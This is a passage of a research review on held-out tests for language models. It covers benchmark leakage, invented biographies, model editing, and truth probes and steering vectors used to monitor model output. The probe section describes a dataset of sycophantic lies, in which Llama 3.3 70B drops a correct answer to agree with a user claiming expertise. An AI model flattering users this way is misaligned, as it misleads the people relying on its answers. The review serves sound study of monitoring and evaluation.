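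They also found that training on part of a benchmark can raise accuracy on the "unseen" part. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of half of the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the seen-unseen gap was close to zero. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not improve, which suggests that the model learned something specific to MuSR, but this evidence is weak because Olmo 3 was already close to guessing on the related benchmark before the training. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact copies of half the items raised accuracy by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 on the other, so the gap captured less than half of the gain on the copied items.

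## 2023 to 2026: Invented facts and pretrained models

Researchers could search the 79,168 training questions of Natural Questions for repeats, but they can seldom do the same with a large language model's pretraining text. Suppose a developer fine-tunes such a model, giving it short further training on a task, with questions about Alan Turing and then tests it on questions about Steve Jobs. Jobs is unseen in fine-tuning, but the pretraining text probably contains many accounts of his life and quiz questions about where he studied. A good score could mean that the Turing questions taught the model to retrieve facts it had stored, or only that the same questions about Jobs were in its pretraining text.

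One solution is to invent the facts. If a person is fictional, the researcher can decide exactly what the model sees about them and at which training step.

### What pretraining has already covered

Deleting the test questions from the pretraining text and retraining the model would not be enough, because variants of them could remain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" The text could still contain a French version, an ungrammatical one, or a question about the city where Lincoln grew up.

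Names are also hard to keep out of training text, even when the developer controls all of it. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text that other models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Leaving one person's article out of such a collection would not remove that person's name from the other articles.

A small gain on unseen items can come entirely from pretraining. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give the official code for terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in biology. The code for "mitochondrion", for example, is GO:0005739. They trained on 400 terms and held out another 400. The model could already give 21 of the held-out codes before fine-tuning. Of the other 379, it got 5.8%, or about 22, right at some point during training.

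The codes are essentially arbitrary, so learning one barely helps with another. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also sampled 50 answers per term from the original model. Held-out terms were more likely to become correct if at least one of those samples was right, so fine-tuning probably made it easier to produce some codes the model had already partly learned. The 5.8% counts any term that was correct after at least one of 20 rounds of training, even if the model later got it wrong, so the lasting gain may be smaller.

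Fine-tuning can also make a model forget. Among the few terms that the original model got right, those left out of training were more likely to become wrong than those included. A seen-unseen gap measured after fine-tuning can therefore reflect both improvement on the seen items and decline on the unseen ones. Scoring both groups before and after fine-tuning would separate the two effects.

### When pretraining is not a leak

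Whether earlier exposure matters depends on the claim the test should support. A company that wants a model to answer questions about its new employees needs to test it on people absent from the pretraining data. A library that wants to index interviews about famous events can test on events the pretraining data covers, because it wants the model to use what it learned in pretraining.

Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin (2026), in *IRC-Bench*, make this argument for a task of the second kind. A model receives a short first-person memory with one name removed and has to supply the name. One passage describes a surprise attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the answer is the attack on Pearl Harbor. The dataset has 25,136 passages about 12,337 entities, and no entity is the answer in both training and test. Aperstein and colleagues say that, for models that receive only a prompt, test entities in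 the pretraining data are not a leak, since knowledge of entities is the task.

That seems right for prompted models. A model could not name Pearl Harbor if it had never seen it in pretraining, so removing it would make the question impossible rather than fairer. It is less clear what the split shows about a fine-tuned model. After training on the other entities, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13.9% to 38.9% exact answers on the held-out ones. Aperstein and colleagues call this genuine generalisation to entities the model has never seen in training, though it is more precise to say that the model became better at naming entities it had mostly seen in pretraining.

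Part of the gain may come from learning what sort of answer the dataset expects. Showing the original model five worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 17.8%, and Aperstein and colleagues suggest that such examples mainly teach the format and how specific the answer should be. Formatting can't explain the whole rise, because the score still went from 20.2% to 51.6% under a lenient rule that accepts partly matching names.

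The split also has a possible leak unrelated to pretraining. Each transcript produced about 16 passages on average, and the split separates entities but not transcripts. A test passage about Rosa Parks could therefore come from the same transcript as a training passage whose answer is the Montgomery bus boycott. The rewriting rules remove only the answer from each passage and keep other people, places and dates, so the training passage could name Rosa Parks next to a date that also appears in the test passage. Holding out whole transcripts as well would prevent this, but chains of shared entities might then join most of the data into one group.

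### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to know whether a model can answer a question about a fact that it has read only as a statement. They generated 100,000 people with unique names and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. The experiment then went as follows:

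1. Train a small language model from scratch on biographies of all 100,000 people, and on nothing else.
2. Fine-tune it on questions and answers about half of them.
3. Ask the same kinds of questions about the other half.

The people in the test appear in the pretraining data but not in the question training data. A developer usually hopes the same is true of a real person such as Steve Jobs, but here it is certain that no question about the test people appeared earlier.

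Inventing the people also makes the two halves equally hard, apart from chance, because the computer drew the attributes at random and each person had the same number of biographies. Any sizeable gap between the halves is therefore the effect of the question training. When researchers sort real questions into seen and unseen groups, the unseen names are usually rarer, so a gap may partly reflect difficulty.

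The result depended heavily on how the biographies were written. In the simplest version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. The other versions varied the wording, the order of the sentences, or both.

| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
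| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

When each person had one biography, fine-tuning all the parameters gave nearly perfect answers about the people in the question training, and the gap between them and unseen people was about 90 points. When each person had five varied and reordered biographies, accuracy on unseen people was 96.6%, so the gap was at most 3.4 points. The question training was the same in both cases, so a large gap on unseen entities can come from how an earlier training step presented the facts, and more question training would not necessarily close it.

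The 9.7% is an average over six attributes, and birth dates alone contribute 5.5 of the 9.7 points. Accuracy on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, was 33%. A model can also get some cities of work right by always guessing New York, where many of the employers are based.

Allen-Zhu and Li probed the model's activations to find out why. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe could not recover a person's employer from the activations at the name. It succeeded only at the word just before the employer, after the model had processed the birth date, city, university and major. The model had stored something like "born on this date, studied at MIT, therefore Meta" instead of linking Meta to Anya. A question that gives only the name leaves out the other details the model needs to recall the employer. When the model had been trained on varied, reordered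 biographies of each person, the probe recovered all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name was complete.

This resembles Behnia and colleagues' finding that changing a fact's position matters more than changing the words around it. It may also explain why models pretrained on the web often do well on unseen entities, since the web describes a well-known person in many ways. Models may also become more accurate about people with a single web page. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, whom they call celebrities, accuracy also rose for the others.

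The order of training steps also mattered. Mixing the questions about half of the people into pretraining from the start gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even with only one biography per person. The model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies. Describing the test only as holding some people "out of the questions" would omit the training order, which raised the score from 9.7% to 86.6%.

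### Other questions about the same people

A model that passes this test for one kind of question may fail it for another. In a companion paper with the same main title, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) kept the same split of people but changed the questions. A model could give nearly everyone's birth date correctly and still struggle to give the birth year alone. Models also failed to classify someone's birth month as even or odd unless they first wrote out the month, despite having 25,000 training examples and only 12 months to classify.

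The worst results came from reversed questions, such as who was born in Princeton on a certain date. Accuracy was close to zero whatever the model's size or training method, unless some of the pretraining text gave the facts in that direction. The pretraining data contained all the necessary facts, and the model could retrieve them when given the name. Testing held-out people only with questions that gave the name would therefore have shown near-perfect generalisation.

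### Holding out a wording for one person at a time

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted the invented biographies to follow a model throughout training. They held out some sentence templates for testing, choosing different ones for each person, to check that the model had learned facts rather than sentences. Anya's birthplace might appear in training as "is a native of" and in the test as "was born in", while for another person the two phrases are swapped.

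This removes a weakness of ordinary template splits, where the held-out wording may be less clear than the others. Here every template appears in training for some people and is held out for others, so differences in clarity average out. However, the test covers only new combinations of person and wording, so it can't show how a model would handle a wording that was absent from training.

Zucchet and colleagues also calculated the lowest average loss a model can reach without any information about individuals. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so lower is better. If there are 200 equally common birthplaces, the best such a model can do is give each a probability of 1/200, for a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. A lower average loss means that the model has learned something about particular people.

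For people who appear nowhere in the training data, a good model should stay at this baseline, but the models became overconfident about these people as soon as they began to learn individual facts. If a model gives one randomly chosen birthplace a probability of 90% and shares the rest among the other 199, its accuracy stays at one in 200, but its average loss rises to about 7.6. A test on unknown people should therefore measure confidence as well as accuracy, or give credit for answering "I don't know".

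### How new an invented fact is

Researchers have since made many datasets of this kind. *FictionalQA* (2025) lists several, including one of made-up news and one for testing whether a model can be made to forget. Most are used with models already pretrained on real text, so some parts of an invented fact have already appeared in the pretraining data.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), for example, used GPT-4 to invent universities similar to those on a list of real ones, then paired each invented name at random with a real answer. The pairing is new, but the relation, the answer and the general look of the name are familiar. Random pairing makes any hint in a name useless, so an invented "Bavarian Institute of Technology" is no more likely to be paired with Munich than with any other city. Asking GPT-4 to avoid names it knows is a weaker safeguard, and searching a large text collection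 for the names would be a better check.

The experimental design in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) separates new facts related to a model's existing knowledge from completely new ones. It helps to state which parts of a held-out test the model could have seen before: the entity, the relation, the answer or their combination.

### A new relation built on an old one

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, keep the entities real and invent the relation. They start with a relation that the model knows, such as the continent of a place, and replace each answer with an arbitrary word. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", then Paris goes with crab and Tokyo with zebra. The test has four steps:

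1. Divide the places into a training group and a held-out group, with at least four training places and one held-out place for each answer.
2. Fine-tune the model on the training places, using four wordings about the animal emblems in an invented novel. The text never mentions continents.
3. Ask about the held-out places in a fifth wording.
4. Count an answer as correct if the model prefers the right animal to all the others used for that relation.

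To answer "crab" for Munich, the model has to use a connection between Munich and Paris that it already knows, so Munich must be familiar from pretraining, as in *IRC-Bench*. But the model can't have learned the answer itself in pretraining, because the animal for Europe was chosen at random.

Mehri and Schütze ran this test on 70 relations and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model scored 100% on its training places for every relation, but scores on held-out places varied widely.

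The best predictor of a fine-tuned model's score on held-out places was how easily a simple classifier could read the old relation from the model before fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze took the activations at the place name, reduced them to 16 numbers, and trained a linear probe to name the continent. They scored the probe only on places it had not trained on. Within each model, the probe's score and the fine-tuned model's score had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 across relations.

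Such a correlation could have simpler causes. A relation might do well because the model has learned its facts better, because the relation has fewer possible answers or more training examples, or because its places are mentioned more often on the web. After adjusting for all of these together, the correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82. The choice of labels also made little difference. In one model, repeating the random draw gave correlations of 0.92 to 0.93, and replacing animals with words from 13 other categories gave correlations within a point of those.

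How well the model could state the old facts was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74. The model can recall some facts on request that do not help it learn anything new, much like the employers in the single biographies. So even if a model knows the continents of the test places, its failure on the new relation may not come from the fine-tuning.

The main result is a little less surprising than it may seem, because the probe also learns from some places and is tested on others. Both scores therefore partly measure whether places with the same answer resemble each other inside the model. Still, a small classifier that can predict which relations will generalise before anyone fine-tunes the model is useful. The errors also fit this account, although most had some other cause. When a model answered "zebra" for Munich, Mehri and Schütze translated the answer back to Asia. The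 translated answer was among the probe's top three for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers among places.

The test holds out both a place and a wording. The perfect training scores come from the four training wordings, so the gap between 100% and the held-out score includes any difficulty with the fifth wording. Asking about the training places in the fifth wording would measure that difficulty separately.

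### PropMEND: new entities, new relations, and both

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, held out two properties separately and then together, which makes their experiment a good worked example. (Eunsol Choi had also helped to build the 2017 dataset. From here on, "Liu and colleagues" means this team and not the one that studied FiD in 2021.)

Liu and colleagues studied model editing. Tests on zsRE mostly measure whether a model can recall an edited fact when the question is reworded, but Liu and colleagues wanted the model to draw conclusions from the fact. If a model learns that Adam Jacobson, an invented man, was born in the US, it should be able to name the currency of his country of birth. Ordinary training on a sentence stating his birthplace rarely gives the model this ability.

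PropMEND is a second neural network that learns to make better edits:

1. Compute the change that ordinary training on the new sentence would make to the language model.
2. Pass this change through the editor, which transforms it.
3. Apply the transformed change to the language model.
4. Ask the edited model follow-up questions, and adjust the editor so that the next edit leads to better answers.

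At test time, the editor is fixed and step 4 only produces a score.

An existing dataset for this task allowed a shortcut, because the answers to 31.9% of its test questions appeared word for word in the new fact. After training on the fact, the model scored 76.0% on such questions about the edit and 7.8% on the rest. Liu and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which each story links an invented person or company to three real entities, such as countries or books. The questions are about the real entities but don't name them.

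"Unseen" here refers to the real entity and the relation in the follow-up question, not to Adam Jacobson. The researchers held out 37 of 189 real entities and 7 of 38 relations from the editor's training, though the language model had learned all of them in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. For the second row, the researchers put the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the model.

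| Method | Both familiar | New entity | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 9.1 |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| PropMEND | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 |

PropMEND's score fell by nearly half when either the entity or the relation was new, and by almost three quarters when both were. The unedited model got 9.1% right when both were new, probably by giving common answers. The edit therefore added fewer than 9 points in that case, compared with 56 points when both were familiar.

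### Why to hold out both at once

Testing new entities and new relations separately would not have been enough to determine the score in the last column. Subtracting both losses, 29.3 and 30.7 points, from 64.0 predicts a score of 4.0, which is lower than the score with no edit. Multiplying gives a better prediction. The score falls to 54% of 64.0 with a new entity and to 52% with a new relation, and 64.0 × 0.54 × 0.52 is about 18, close to the measured 17.7.

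Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second language model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and with a larger editor for each model. The last column of the table gives the predicted score, calculated by multiplication, and is not from their paper.

| Language model and editor size | Both familiar | New entity | New relation | Both new | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 163 million | 64.0 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 | 18.1 |
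| Qwen, 3.4 billion | 98.5 | 42.2 | 42.9 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 159 million | 76.7 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 18.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama, 2.8 billion | 97.8 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 20.9 | 18.2 |

The predictions are within 3 points in all four rows. This rule of thumb comes from one dataset, and it is hard to interpret because part of each score comes from guessing. Still, it suggests that separate tests of new entities and new relations can overstate performance on completely new questions by a factor of two.

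Liu and colleagues observe that scores tend to be higher for new entities than for new relations, and suggest that the two differ in difficulty, but their results don't show which is harder. The differences are only 1.4 points for Qwen and 0.7 for Llama, and for Qwen the order reverses with the larger editor. With only seven held-out relations, a different choice of relations could easily shift the score by more than that.

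Some held-out items are also close to training items. The editor trained on questions about pandas and was tested on giant pandas. It also trained on questions about which writing system a language uses, and one of the seven "new" relations is the name of a language's alphabet or script. These overlaps probably inflate the scores on new items slightly.

### How much of the drop is difficulty?

PropMEND's score fell by 46.3 points between familiar items and items with both parts new. The new items may also be harder in themselves. Putting the fact in the prompt is a way to check this, because that method does not use the editor and so is not affected by gaps in the editor's training. Its score also fell, from 63.1 to 51.9. Liu and colleagues do not use these figures to correct the gap, so the subtractions in this table are not part of their results.

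| Test | Drop with PropMEND | Drop with fact in prompt | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entity | 29.3 | 3.7 | 25.6 |
| New relation | 30.7 | 4.5 | 26.2 |
| Both new | 46.3 | 11.2 | 35.1 |

On this reckoning, about 11 of the 46 points may reflect harder items, and the other 35 would be due to novelty. The calculation relies on two assumptions:

- **Novelty affects only the editor.** Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the language model on 500 simple questions from the same dataset. If those covered only familiar items, the prompted model also had an advantage on them, and difficulty accounts for less than 11 points.
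- **Harder items cost both methods the same number of points.** They might instead cost the same share of the score. For Qwen this hardly matters, because the two methods start from almost the same score on familiar items, and the remainder is again about 35 points.

Llama's results show how fragile the second assumption can be. With the fact in the prompt, its score fell from 38.1 to 31.7, while PropMEND's fell from 76.7 to 18.3. Subtracting Llama's drop from PropMEND's leaves 52 points for novelty, but scaling PropMEND's score by Llama's proportional drop leaves about 45. With the fact in the prompt, Llama scored 3.4 points higher on the new entities than on familiar ones, while Qwen scored 3.7 points lower. Which questions were harder thus depended on the model, so any such correction is uncertain by several points.

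Liu and colleagues also asked direct questions, such as what the currency of the US is. Before any edit, Qwen answered 91.2% of these correctly for familiar items and 91.1% when both parts were new, so missing knowledge cannot explain the 46-point drop. By this measure the new items were no harder, and novelty would account for nearly all of the drop. But direct questions leave out the step of combining two facts, which may be where the extra difficulty lies. A fair estimate is that novelty accounts for between 35 and 46 points of Qwen's drop.

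After editing, accuracy on the direct questions rose to 93.6% for familiar items but fell to 85.8% when both parts were new. Learning where Adam Jacobson was born should not change what a model knows about other things, so the drop means that the editor damaged some existing knowledge when it handled material it had not been trained on.

As with the 2017 relation split, the correction would be unnecessary if researchers trained a second editor with the held-out entities and relations included and scored both editors on the same questions.

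### A wider gap without a lower score

Liu and colleagues also trained an editor with about 20 times as many parameters on 30,000 stories instead of 4,000. On Qwen, the score on familiar items rose from 64.0 to 98.5, while the score on items with both parts new barely changed, from 17.7 to 17.8. The gap between these scores therefore grew from 46 points to 81, although the larger editor did no worse on items with both parts new and scored 7 to 10 points higher on items with only one new part.

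Someone who compared only the gaps would have chosen the smaller editor. MEMIT, an older editing method that did not train on these stories, had a much smaller gap than PropMEND but did worse on every set. It scored 16.0 on familiar items and 9.6 when both parts were new, a gap of 6.4 points.

Liu and colleagues increased the editor's size and its training data together, but the extra stories used the same entities and relations as before. Neither change was likely to teach the editor much about relations absent from its training data. The obvious next experiment would be to add entities and relations to the training data, instead of more stories about the same ones.

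## 2025 to 2026: Held-out tests of probes and steering

A probe is trained, so it can memorise names and wordings just as a question-answering model can. Some probes predict whether a statement is true, and others predict whether a model's answer is wrong. They take so little compute to run that developers can use them to monitor all of a model's output. A probe used this way has to work on people and subjects that were not in its training data.

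### What a truth probe learns

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual procedure. They run true and false statements through a language model and record its activations at the end of each statement, at one layer. For Llama 3.1 8B this gives a list h of 4,096 numbers. The probe then computes

probability that the statement is true = σ(w · (h − μ))

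where μ is the average of h over the training statements, w is a list of learned weights, and σ turns any number into a probability. Researchers call w a truth direction.

This procedure does not ensure that the probe detects truth, because the activations also reflect a statement's names, topic and wording, and the probe uses whatever separates true statements from false ones in the training data. If most training statements about Turing are true and most about Jobs are false, the probe may learn to recognise the names. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and 1,116 training statements, as in the simplest test here, could fit almost any labelling of those statements, including a random one.

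These studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means every false statement scores above every true one, so the probe separates the two groups perfectly but in the wrong order.

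### The same people on both sides

In ScientistQA, a language model chooses which of two scientists fits a description, and a detector predicts whether the choice is right. If the model gets most questions about Turing right, a detector can do well on those questions by recognising Turing. Llama 3.1 8B could recall the facts for 1,077 questions, which form 335 groups by person, averaging about three questions each. Under a random 80/20 split, about 96% of test questions still share a group with a training question.

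*When the Wrong Key Wins* tests two detectors on a random split and on a split that keeps each person's questions together. The perturbation detector blanks out parts of the question, records how the model's preference between the two scientists changes, deletes the most influential part and repeats. It also uses some activations. The activation probe is a small neural network that uses only activations. The table shows AUROC.

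| Model and questions | Perturbation, people kept together | Perturbation, random split | Activation probe, people kept together | Activation probe, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known facts | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Llama, all questions | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.626 | 0.808 |
| Mistral, known facts | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Qwen, known facts | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.713 | 0.863 |

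For Llama on known facts, the perturbation detector scored 0.009 higher on the random split than on the held-out split, and the activation probe scored 0.139 higher. The paper's text gives the activation probe's held-out score as 0.730 instead of 0.765, which would raise its difference to 0.174. The text also states that the comparison excludes Mistral and Qwen, although the table lists them, so the Llama rows are more trustworthy.

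The paper also notes that the scores with people kept together come from five-fold cross-validation, while the random-split scores come from separate draws of a single test set. Cross-validation of this kind usually ranks the outputs of five separately trained detectors in one list, which can lower AUROC slightly if one detector gives higher scores overall. This might explain a difference of 0.009, but is very unlikely to explain one of 0.139.

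If the Mistral figures are right, a developer who used a random split would also choose the wrong detector. The activation probe scores higher on the random split, but it falls 14 points behind when the people in the test set were not in the training data.

In a harder test, the researchers trained the detectors on ScientistQA and applied them unchanged to 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The perturbation detector scored 0.931, one activation probe scored 0.677, and another scored 0.471, slightly worse than guessing. The perturbation detector did better here than on new scientists, probably because the questions were easier. Many of the subjects were famous, and the test included only questions where Llama had knowledge of both candidates.

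AUROC also doesn't show whether a detector's cut-off still works on new entities. In a related test with Mistral, the perturbation detector's AUROC rose from 0.822 on new scientists to 0.850 on the new subjects, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, fell from 0.739 to 0.679. The detector still ranked the answers well, but its fixed cut-off of 0.5 separated right from wrong answers less accurately. A monitor that raises an alarm needs a cut-off, so developers should test the cut-off on unseen entities too.

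### Truth probes on unseen relations

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a much larger set of true and false statements from Wikidata facts. It covers 37 relations, with one handwritten template for each. Every subject appears in one true and one false statement that differ only in the answer:

- Bruce Darnell served in United States Army. (true)
- Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps. (false)

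Each false answer is the correct answer for another subject of the same relation. The true and false statements share a subject and template, so a probe cannot identify the true one from the subject and template alone.

Wu and Wei then split the data by relation. The test relations include given name, subclass of, original language, spouse and operator. As in the 2017 relation split, the test wording is also new, and the same people can appear in both training and test data. Some of the 37 relations are also very similar. One template begins "The language of" and another "The original language of", so original language is hardly a new relation if the other one is in training.

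Wu and Wei found a spelling cue in two of the test relations. In one pair, the given name of Genichi Kawakami is either "Gen'ichi" or "Angelo", and anyone can pick the right one without having heard of Kawakami. They had removed facts whose subject and answer share a word, but apparently missed this one because of the apostrophe. A classifier that saw one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on "subclass of". They left both relations in the test set. A probe trained on other relations would benefit from the cue only if it had learned to compare spellings from those relations.

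The probes did well overall. With a million training statements, AUROC rose from 0.82 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.944 for the largest, with 72 billion. The probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC, roughly followed

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, so each doubling in size cut the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The probe got halfway from guessing to its best score with 8,200 labels on the smallest model and only 240 on the largest.

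All these scores are for unseen relations and, as in 2017, there is no matching score for seen relations. Scores levelled off as the number of labels increased but, as with PropMEND's extra stories, the extra labels added no new relations.

Some shortcuts would work for many relations. In one pair about the party membership of A. Boovaraghamoorthy, the true statement names the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam and the false one names the National Socialist German Workers' Party. A probe could tell them apart by checking whether the person's name and the party seem to come from the same country. The same check would help with citizenship, language and place of birth, so holding out relations would not remove the shortcut. The check would not help if the false answers came from the right country, as in the Bruce Darnell pair.

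### Transfer to other tasks, prompts and kinds of falsehood

A probe can also fail when the wording changes slightly. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way, because adding "not" makes a statement about a matching pair false and one about a mismatched pair true. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

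Tasks that were much less similar sometimes shared a truth direction. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negated and combined ones. But a probe trained to judge how many of two listed cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five.

Poulis and colleagues also trained a probe on the five-city task, and it scored 0.82 on the same test. The 2017 relation split had no such comparison. The two-city probe was almost perfect on its own task but scored roughly 43 points lower on this test. About 18 of those points reflect the harder task, and the other 25 reflect the task being new to the probe. A 2025 study by Bao and colleagues had found that truth probes transfer well to simple logical variants of a statement but less well to exam and trivia questions. Poulis and colleagues suggest that difficulty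 partly explains the weaker transfer.

Adding "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the truth direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one, and probes trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers. Results were similar in the layers that matter when both prompts ended in the same punctuation, so punctuation probably didn't cause the change. Probes trained with differently worded instructions had similar directions, so the presence of an instruction seems to matter more than its exact words.

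Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of falsehood. They used five ordinary kinds of truth, such as facts about the world, logic and fiction, and two unusual kinds of lie:

- **Sycophantic lies:** Llama 3.3 70B answers a science question, then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
- **Inverted lies:** the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then breaks the user's expectation, so the dataset counts it as the lie.

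Probes trained on any of the five ordinary kinds transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual kinds. A probe trained on inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. The labels partly explain this reversal. If the training statements labelled "lie" are factually true, a probe that picks up factual truth will learn to classify true statements as lies.

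A single probe trained on every kind of lie did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one kind often fails to find it. That seems right, but the result does not show that the probe would recognise a new kind of lie, because the test included only kinds it had trained on. Leaving one kind out of training at a time, then testing on that kind, would check this.

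A weighted comparison of the two probes' directions accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between pairs of datasets, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. The weighted comparison gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. It requires a probe trained on the target dataset, so developers cannot use it to predict transfer to a kind of lie that nobody has labelled yet.

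Transfer also depends on the language model's training. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version.

### A steering vector that passed its target test

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to correct an error. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) tested one on a logic task. The model reads a premise and a conclusion and answers "entailment" if the conclusion follows or "contradiction" if it is false.

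| Premise | Conclusion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob. | Bob is a friend of Alice. | entailment |
| Alice is taller than Bob. Bob is taller than Charlie. | Alice is taller than Charlie. | entailment |
| Alice is married to Bob. | Alice is married to Alice. | contradiction |
| Alice is next to Bob. Bob is next to Charlie. | Alice is next to Charlie. | contradiction |

The last label is debatable, since three people at a small round table are all next to each other.

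Yuan and Vlachos made separate splits with new entities, new entity-relation pairs and new relations. Before any steering, Llama 3.2 1B had the following accuracy:

| Split | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 65.2% |
| New entities | 49.9% |
| New entity-relation pairs | 49.8% |
| New relations | 99.5% |

Llama almost always answered "entailment". Across all the splits, it got none of the 4,957 contradictions right and missed only 31 of the 11,427 entailments. Its accuracy on each split is therefore close to the share of entailments there, which is about half with new entities and nearly all with new relations. This is a simpler explanation of the scores than Yuan and Vlachos's, which is that the model's reasoning is sensitive to which entities and relations overlap. They had not trained this model on the other side of any split, so the scores do not measure a seen-unseen gap.

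To correct the error, the researchers took 100 contradictions that Llama answered correctly when the prompt included worked examples, and 100 that it got wrong. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations. They added it at layer 13 of 16, and only for the rules whose answer is "contradiction". Accuracy on those rules rose to 100%, and results on the other rules did not change.

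They then added the same vector while Llama answered 500 examples of the first two rules, which it had already mastered. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and in all 298 errors Llama wrongly answered "contradiction". The vector had mostly made the model more likely to write that word. The two groups of examples used to compute it were all contradictions, so the main difference between the groups was the answer Llama was about to give.

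None of the three held-out splits would have revealed this shortcut in the target test. A program that always prints "contradiction" scores 100% on the target rules, whether the people, pairs or relations are familiar or new. Holding out a property removes only the shortcuts that depend on that property, and this one depended on every target example having the same answer on both sides of each split.

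Other checks supported the explanation. Adding the vector only while the model wrote its final answer corrected 100% of the errors, while adding it only during the written reasoning corrected none. Directly raising the score of the word "contradiction" had the same effect as the vector. On a test of spatial reasoning, either method made a model that had always answered "entailment" (71% correct) always answer "contradiction" (29% correct).

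The drop to 40.4% applies only to a steering strength of 1.5. According to the text, no strength corrects the target rules without damaging the others, but a table reports 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1. An appendix suggests that the table's figures cover only contradictions, in which case they are consistent with the text. If they cover both answers, weaker steering might have worked.

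A test on rules that use the same two answers, but where "contradiction" is wrong, exposed the shortcut. General knowledge questions would have missed it because their answers do not include that word. Yuan and Vlachos propose counting a vector as a genuine repair if accuracy on mastered rules stays at 95% or more, but this criterion is too generous. A vector that made the model answer "contradiction" whenever a conclusion repeats a name would fix the marriage rule and leave the first two rules intact, but the model would then also reject "Alice is as tall as Alice".
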